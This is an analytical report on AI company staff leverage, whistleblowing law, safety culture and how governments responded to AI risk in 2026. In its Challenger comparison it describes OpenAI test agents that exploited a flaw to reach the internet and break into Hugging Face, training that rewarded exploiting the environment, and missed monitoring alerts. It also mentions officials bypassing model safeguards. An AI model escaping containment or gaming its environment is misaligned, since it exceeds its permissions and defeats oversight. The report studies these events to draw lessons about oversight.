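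## Staff pressure, whistleblowing and safety culture

Some employees of an AI developer know things about it that regulators, insurers and customers struggle to find out. An engineer can see that the company skipped a test and may have heard why. Many employees also have skills that are hard to replace. They can use their knowledge and skills as leverage to push for more caution, although the company pays their salaries and can fire them.

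### Why staff have leverage, and when they lose it

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave or stay and argue. Their arguments carry more weight when they could easily leave. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals are eager to hire those who do. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman returned to the company within five days of his dismissal.

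Those employees were not asking for more caution. Many admired Altman, and many expected to sell shares in a deal that his dismissal had put in doubt. Shares give staff a reason to want the company to grow quickly, and unvested shares give them a reason to keep quiet until the shares vest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about AI after working there for four months. His shares would have vested after six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and someone with more money at stake might have waited until then.

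A company can also use a non-disparagement agreement to restrict what people say after they leave. They promise not to criticise the company, often in exchange for money or shares. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company undermined it by enforcing such an agreement.

A large company can usually absorb one resignation, so employees have more influence when they act together. But even a joint letter can feel risky to sign. akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who saved a copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on the day it appeared, counted 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134, even though the letter was mild. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that it did not call for an immediate slowdown and that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.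 Because company leaders signed it too, the letter put more pressure on the government than on the companies.

### Google's pledge not to build weapons

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, in a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work, and some resigned in May. Google decided not to renew the contract. Fortune (2018) reported that in June Google published principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance.

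The employees got Google to leave Project Maven, although the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Google's broader pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that the company removed it in February 2025. According to The Next Web, Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Only Google's own preference had kept the pledge in place, and many of the people who had fought for it had left by then.

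### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within a week of the report, Altman had apologised and OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from the promise unless the promise was mutual.

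This victory seems to have lasted longer than the one at Google, since there is no public sign that OpenAI has brought the terms back. The demand was also much easier to meet, because dropping the terms cost OpenAI no revenue and gave its rivals no advantage, while keeping them would have made it harder to recruit.

A month later, current and former employees of several developers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites in its discussion of whistleblowers. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, create an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish people who spoke out. California has since put some of these demands into law.

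### Google staff try again

On 27 April 2026, about 600 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai not to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for classified work. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter later drew about a thousand signatures, but Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

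In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) asked current and former employees why they had lost their influence. One former employee, Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, blamed industry-wide layoffs and executives' hope that AI could replace engineers. She also said Google shut down internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know that the contract existed.

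Google also had more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing them. OpenAI did partly back down over its contract after staff protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, though the promise did not itself change the contract. The boycott may have mattered more than the protests.

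Some staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to form a union. In a vote among DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union, 98% backed the attempt (Fortune, 2026), but these employees had already joined a union and so were likely to support it. Two unions applied in November for a formal ballot after talks with the company failed. The ballot would cover about 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

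*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that union organisers at DeepMind want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. A union contract could outlast a petition because Google could not quietly delete it from a website. But British law requires employers to negotiate with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could decline to discuss weapons whatever the ballot result.

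### A resignation at Anthropic and three dismissals at OpenAI

Coxon wrote in his resignation post that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post had more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. The warnings were similar, so the difference probably had more to do with timing, as Coxon's came after a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents.

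*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action and that several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. Any changes Anthropic made because he left are harder to identify. He had not accused the company of misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that it would have to later.

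A month afterwards, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports that the researchers feared the dismissals would discourage open disagreement.

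According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked three researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. OpenAI has good reasons to guard some secrets, such as flaws in its security. But if its remaining staff can't tell which conversations are allowed, they may avoid legitimate ones.

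### How a worker decides whether to report a danger

Legal protection against retaliation can leave most dangers unreported, because fear is only one reason employees stay silent. An employee who reports a danger has usually noticed it, felt responsible for acting, expected someone to listen, and decided that the likely retaliation was bearable. In a hypothetical company, 80% of the engineers who come across a danger recognise it, half of those feel responsible, half of those expect someone to listen, and half of those are not too afraid to report it. Only 10% of the engineers would then report the danger, and removing all fear of retaliation would raise this to 20%.

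People often decide whether something is dangerous by watching those around them. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. An odd result in a safety test is more ambiguous than smoke, and an engineer whose colleagues carry on working may conclude that they understand the result better.

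Darley and Latané also studied responsibility that year, by having students overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Later studies found that the presence of other bystanders made less difference in obviously dangerous emergencies. The AI risks that concern developers are rarely so obvious, and staff can more easily assume that somebody else will act when it is unclear which product team is responsible. Some staff feel responsible because of their jobs. The Google employees who opposed classified work wrote that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility", according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026).

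The expectation of being ignored may silence more people than fear does. In surveys by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, federal employees who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet cited the belief that nothing would happen more often than the risk of reprisal. Staff at AI companies have some reason for similar doubts. According to The Next Web, a DeepMind engineer who signed the Google letter said that the main response to concerns had been to encourage staff to trust the company's leaders. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who report problems at AI companies, none of the employees of frontier AI companies who responded was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer such a survey may be unusually distrustful. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites the survey result as a reason for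 California to hire more experts.

Retaliation is a realistic fear. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their job. This figure may be too high, because it relies on whistleblowers' own accounts and those who suffered may be easier to find than those who didn't.

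Researchers also have trouble predicting who will speak up. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples and found that personal and workplace characteristics were more closely related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they did. A company should therefore not rely on a survey in which most staff say they would report a danger.

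### Challenger and the slow acceptance of danger

How well these decisions go depends partly on an organisation's *safety culture*, its shared habits and expectations about how people report and weigh danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of how safety culture can fail. It is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

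Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach the rings, but engineers found burn damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the rings could survive that much damage, and kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the process and widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

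On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold could stiffen the boosters' O-rings. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The evidence did look weak, because the engineers had compared temperatures mainly among flights with O-ring damage. The commission that investigated the accident looked at every flight and found damage on the four coldest launches, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

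Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had mostly followed NASA's rules, which required engineers to justify each decision to fly. Her account differs from the popular one, in which managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Pressure to launch mattered, but it had shaped what everyone thought of as normal long before the evening before the launch. If she is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented the accident.

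The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has some of the same features. In late May 2026, a team inside OpenAI noticed that models in testing were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face in July and that OpenAI did not find out for a week. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Engineers who often see this behaviour may come to see another case as routine.

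But the comparison with Challenger is incomplete. NASA's standards shifted over more than four years and left a written record, while OpenAI's warnings came within a few weeks. The public evidence does not show that anyone at OpenAI reviewed the escapes and judged them acceptable, the central step in Vaughan's account. The people who saw the alerts may not have understood them or told the right colleagues.

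There is also some evidence for the simpler explanation that Vaughan rejected at NASA, which is that managers knowingly chose speed over safety. Months before the break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who were citing *The New York Times*, so the account is third-hand and may not be accurate.

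OpenAI has since built new monitors, which in a replay of the events flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but the designers knew what they were looking for. A better test would be whether the monitors catch a new kind of misbehaviour, and whether the person who receives the alert has the authority to stop the evaluation.

Managers can change a safety culture, at least where the dangers are familiar. In a 2002 field experiment at a maintenance centre, Dov Zohar gave some supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety. Their teams had fewer minor injuries and wore earplugs more often, while the comparison teams stayed about the same. AI companies have no equivalent of minor injuries that happen every week, so they would need to measure another outcome, such as how long a serious alert goes unanswered.

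### What outsiders can see of internal channels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach through the company's Raising Concerns Policy and request a summary of test results. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework only 25% for "speak-up culture" because it guaranteed neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute urged three Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, to set up whistleblower policies and publicise them.

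Outsiders can see a developer's policies much more easily than their results. They generally don't know how many concerns employees raise, how many lead to a change, or what happens to the people who raised them. Even if these numbers were public, they would be hard to interpret. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital units in the 1990s, she found more recorded drug errors in those with better leadership, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit mistakes. A developer with no internal reports could be very safe, or its employees could be too frightened to report problems.

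Outside evaluators who work inside a company could provide a partial check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators first take a serious concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They would also need protection from retaliation by the developer and their own employer. While these arrangements are voluntary, a developer can refuse to include reporting to the government.

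### Which whistleblowers the law protects

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety staff at frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | A right to sue over retaliation; an anonymous internal channel at the largest developers |
| California, general labour law | Employees of any company | Suspected breaches of any law | A right to sue over retaliation |
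| European Union, Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Protection from retaliation, including for people who go straight to a regulator |
| United Kingdom, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety | Compensation with no upper limit |
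| United States, securities law | People who report to the financial regulator | Breaches such as misleading investors | Protection from retaliation; 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases |

SB 53 is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI developers. It matters most when a danger is severe but legal, since California's general law already covers reports of illegal conduct. But it protects only employees whose work involves assessing risks, managing safety or responding to incidents, according to the National Law Review. An engineer on a product team who discovers the same danger may not be covered. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The *California Report* had noted that wider coverage could improve accountability but would cost developers more.

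The danger also has to be specific, substantial and catastrophic, roughly meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The San Francisco Public Press calls the test for protection "a high hurdle". An employee often has only part of the evidence, and may have to risk their career by guessing whether a court would find the danger large enough. British law has no such threshold, so DeepMind's staff in London may be better protected than their colleagues in California when they report a smaller danger.

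It is also unclear how many companies SB 53 covers, because it applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and companies don't always publish how many they used. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as covered from public information, and only OpenAI as large enough to face the stricter duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees, also lists Google and Anthropic among the developers under Californian and European rules.

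The law would probably not have protected the three OpenAI researchers' conversations with an outside safety group, whatever they discussed, because it covers reports to the authorities, to managers and to colleagues who can investigate the problem. According to Tech Policy Press, the largest developers must accept anonymous internal reports and update the whistleblower every month. The updates could reassure employees who expect to be ignored, though an update with no progress to report may confirm that expectation.

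Some laws also reward whistleblowers financially. Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered 41% of frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. A similar reward under SB 53 would be less tempting, because even 30% of its maximum $1 million penalty would be $300,000, which is little compared with the equity a senior researcher might lose.

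We have very little evidence yet about how AI workers use these protections. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in California, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). He says he repeatedly warned about bias and other risks in Grok, the company's chatbot (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). These are allegations, and a dismissal can have several causes. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on the reports that SB 53 whistleblowers submit. A low number could mean that developers had few serious problems, that they had fixed them internally, or that their staff were still afraid to report them.

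## What moves governments to act

Whistleblowers who go to a regulator or legislator still need someone in government to act. A government makes at least three decisions about a risk. Politicians decide whether to put it on the agenda, meaning whether to spend any time on it. If they do, they decide whether to adopt a rule and which one. Officials then decide how strictly to enforce any rule the politicians adopt. Pressure strong enough to get a risk onto the agenda may fade before a regulator has to hire inspectors.

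| Decision | Who makes it | What can push them to act | What can hold them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting AI risk on the agenda | Heads of government, party leaders, committee chairs | Votes; a shocking event; warnings from experts | Other crises; a harm that nobody has seen yet |
| Choosing a rule | Legislators, ministers and their staff | A proposal that is ready to use; fear of blame | Lobbying; fear of falling behind other countries; disagreement about what to do |
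| Enforcing the rule | Regulators and prosecutors | A clear breach; complaints; political backing | Too few specialists; expensive lawsuits; reliance on companies for information |

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major change usually needs a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. In September 2026 Congress had only the recognised problem. Dozens of members had called for action on AI. But Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas of an earlier House task force, and called consensus "elusive".

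### Focusing events and the fear of blame

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Politicians can follow only a few issues at once, and a disaster can make one of them a priority. It also gives people who already have a proposal a chance to get it adopted. For example, two years after the gas leak at Bhopal, Congress passed a law that required American factories to report their toxic releases. King and Lenox later used the reported figures to test Responsible Care.

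Some AI risks may not cause a smaller disaster before a large one. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI argued in its first report that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

Politicians also have weak reasons to prevent a disaster that nobody has seen. Healy and Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although they estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. If an AI disaster had a 2% chance of happening each year, a minister who expected to serve four years would face about an 8% chance of one in that time, whereas companies that disliked a new rule would complain within weeks. A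 minister who cared only about blame would probably wait. A specific warning can change this, because the minister would look much worse for ignoring it if the disaster then happened.

### What 7,300 legislative offices did with an email

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets legislators to pay attention to AI. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the United States, and invited them to a webinar. Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background about the think tank. Each type had two versions, one emphasising technological competition and the other ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested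 because of facial recognition software.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Offices responded about equally to emails about competition and emails about ethics. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in a later summary, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, that this was true of both parties. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, so the emails worked least well where legislators had the least access to other information.

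These percentages are relative to the control group. If 10% of the control offices had engaged, 12.8% of the offices sent expert information and 13.4% of those sent stories would have done so. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance would often produce a gap of 0.6 percentage points, so the experiment gives no reason to think that stories work better than expert information. Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the experiment is good evidence that each works better than a bland introduction.

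But engagement is a weak measure of action, since an aide may click out of curiosity and never mention AI to the legislator. If 2% of engaged offices went on to sponsor a bill, raising engagement from 10% to 13.4% across 7,300 offices would produce about five extra bills. Even that is probably too many, because offices that engage only because of a good story are likely to be less interested than those that would have engaged anyway. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had strong views about AI.

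Adam Zelizer used a better measure in experiments on other topics, described in his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018). He briefed randomly chosen state legislators on pending bills, and they became more likely to cosponsor those bills, publicly adding their names in support. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that legislators who shared an office with them also changed their behaviour. The Niskanen Center also covers a study by Christian Fong, which found that when members of Congress joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's issues. Expert advice may therefore reach most legislators through a colleague they trust, and an experiment that counts each office's clicks would miss this.

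### Voters and lobbyists

Politicians sometimes change their votes when they learn what their constituents think. Butler and Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave randomly chosen legislators the results for their districts (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But they were voting on a single proposal. A legislator who learns from a poll that most people want "rules for AI" still doesn't know whether to require audits or ban a data centre.

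Until recently, American politicians could also ignore AI with little political risk. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, calls AI policy "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election and notes that AI did not appear on Gallup's list of the issues Americans cared about most. When few voters pay attention, lobbyists face less opposition.

Companies were already spending more on lobbying before the 2026 campaign. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 and Nvidia spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 a year earlier. Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, both company records. The totals do not show what the companies asked for or whether they got it, and Meta also lobbies on many issues other than AI.

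Campaign donations can help people get meetings with senior officials. Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns (*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, 2016). The group told only some offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

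Lobbying may have made AI more partisan too. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, partly because neither party had yet claimed the issue and nonpartisan academics were influential. Supporters of a bill could also attach it to whichever policy area was least controversial. Agreement became harder as lobbyists coordinated and legislators moved from gathering information to restricting what companies could do. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted responded, so the debates are better evidence than the survey percentages.

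### How Washington's position changed in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release |
| By 13 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for all customers |
| By 27 June | The government lets Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms |
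| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public, after first limiting it to trusted partners at the government's request |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord, and Trump backs a rapid expansion of data centres |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress, and local voters reject data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures |

The order of 2 June was mild. Tanner and colleagues explain that it set up a classified process for deciding which models to cover, but expressly ruled out compulsory licences or approval before release. Less than two weeks later, the government used its existing export control powers to restrict models that Anthropic had released that week. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government cited national security.

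Fear of cyberattacks is the best-supported explanation for these restrictions. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The government then asked OpenAI to limit its next model too (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #77*), so its concern extended beyond Anthropic.

A dislike of Anthropic may also have played a part. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaws had damaged the government's trust. *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raises the possibility that the government wanted to punish the company. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon, and on 5 June Trump had signed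 a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Anthropic also received an order, whereas OpenAI received a request, but a request may have been enough because OpenAI had not yet released its model. That the government wanted to punish Anthropic remains conjecture.

The government's reasons for relenting are also unclear. On 15 June, ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that cybersecurity executives wanted the directive lifted because keeping it could help America's adversaries. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. Twelve days later, the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported the exception for trusted firms. The executives may have persuaded officials, but Anthropic may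 also have fixed enough of the problems.

### Why the September accord was voluntary

By September, the break-in at Hugging Face had given the government a focusing event. Duball cites the series of cyber incidents and developers' own calls for a slower pace as reasons safety concerns had "reached a boiling point". Trump still opposed legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

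Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An executive order signed the same day directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that this did not change the legal definition. The order therefore imposed no safety duty on developers.

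There is some evidence that rivalry with China is one reason the US avoids binding rules. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump refused to cooperate despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, China's leader. An opinion article, Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), argues that once an administration treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can call any slowdown dangerous. This does not prove that the president believed the argument, since a government that opposed regulation for other reasons could also cite China.

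Trump was probably not concerned mainly with votes, although the midterm elections were five weeks away and a voluntary accord was a much quicker way to look active than a law. On the day of the accord, he also promoted data centres, which a president focused on votes would probably have avoided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community.

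### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Polls differed widely on how much AI influenced votes in the elections. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) similarly reported from exit polls that data centres were a top issue for most voters. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal looked at what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

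Both results can be right. A voter who cares most about prices may still call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it separately, but will not choose it as the main reason for their vote. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, and someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on whether developers should test models for dangerous abilities.

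Voters decided on data centres directly in the 41 ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found big majorities against building them locally. The evidence that members of Congress lost their seats because of AI policy is much weaker. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known by the next day had records favourable to AI development. To learn whether those records hurt them, we would need to know how many Republicans in similar districts had the same records and won. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so many of the 13 would have lost anyway.

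Campaign spending has the same problem. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. Their network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, by Gage's count. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes a rival group calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

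That rival, Public First, received much of its money from Anthropic and supported candidates in both parties who favoured safety rules. Of the candidates Gage lists as backed by Public First, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. A national swing towards the Democrats explains this pattern more simply than support for safety rules, which the losing Republicans also favoured. The candidates also ran in different districts, which may explain some of the difference.

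The spending could still influence Congress, because legislators may act on their fear of what a group could do to them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that industry-backed groups were changing their tactics even before the election because of a backlash in both parties. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency groups get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have reduced it. The same may apply to AI groups.

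Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the election may decide AI policy, even though AI did not decide the result. He expects Congress to pass a law requiring AI testing in early 2027, because Democrats will need few Republican votes in the Senate and members will be less afraid of industry money. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, claims that voters backed AI safeguards, but she is a Democratic congresswoman who sponsors such legislation. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) notes that many different kinds of Democrats won, with little agreement about what to do.

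### Europe, Britain and China

| Government | Where fear of harm strengthened action | Where fear of falling behind may have weakened it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Limits on new models that could help hackers | No binding rules in the September accord; no safety cooperation with China | Temporary limits and voluntary promises |
| European Union | A ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of people | Duties for high-risk systems postponed by 16 months | A binding law, partly postponed |
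| United Kingdom | A call for countries to keep AI under human control | International principles put ahead of a British AI bill | A diplomatic proposal |
| China | A plan for faster legislation and for safety standards | No clear example in the November plan | A plan, with the rules still to come |

The EU's delay covers systems used in sensitive decisions such as hiring and lending, and leaves the duties on general-purpose models in place. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. European officials justified the delay partly by saying that the technical standards companies needed were late. They also presented it as part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive, and the heads of more than 40 of those companies had asked for a two-year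 pause in July 2025. Late standards can explain why officials needed more time, but not why they also wanted to cut the cost of other digital rules.

The same amendment added the ban on "nudification" apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators thus loosened one part of the AI Act while tightening another. Few European companies would want to defend these apps, which have obvious victims. An unfair hiring system may harm more people, but its victims are much less visible.

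On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, openly expressed a fear of harm from AI, warning that it might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure, independent checks and beneficial uses. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

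Britain may be willing to regulate if other countries do too, like the matching firms in the two-firm race. It might worry that if it acted alone, developers would release their models there later or invest elsewhere. An international agreement also makes more sense than a British law for a model trained in California. But proposing an agreement is easier for a government than passing a law that companies in its own country must obey, so we can't tell from the proposal alone which motive matters more.

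China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The Center for AI Safety reports that Xi had called in July for measures to "forestall loss-of-control". In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026). Such direct language is unusual for the journal and makes fear of harm a plausible motive.

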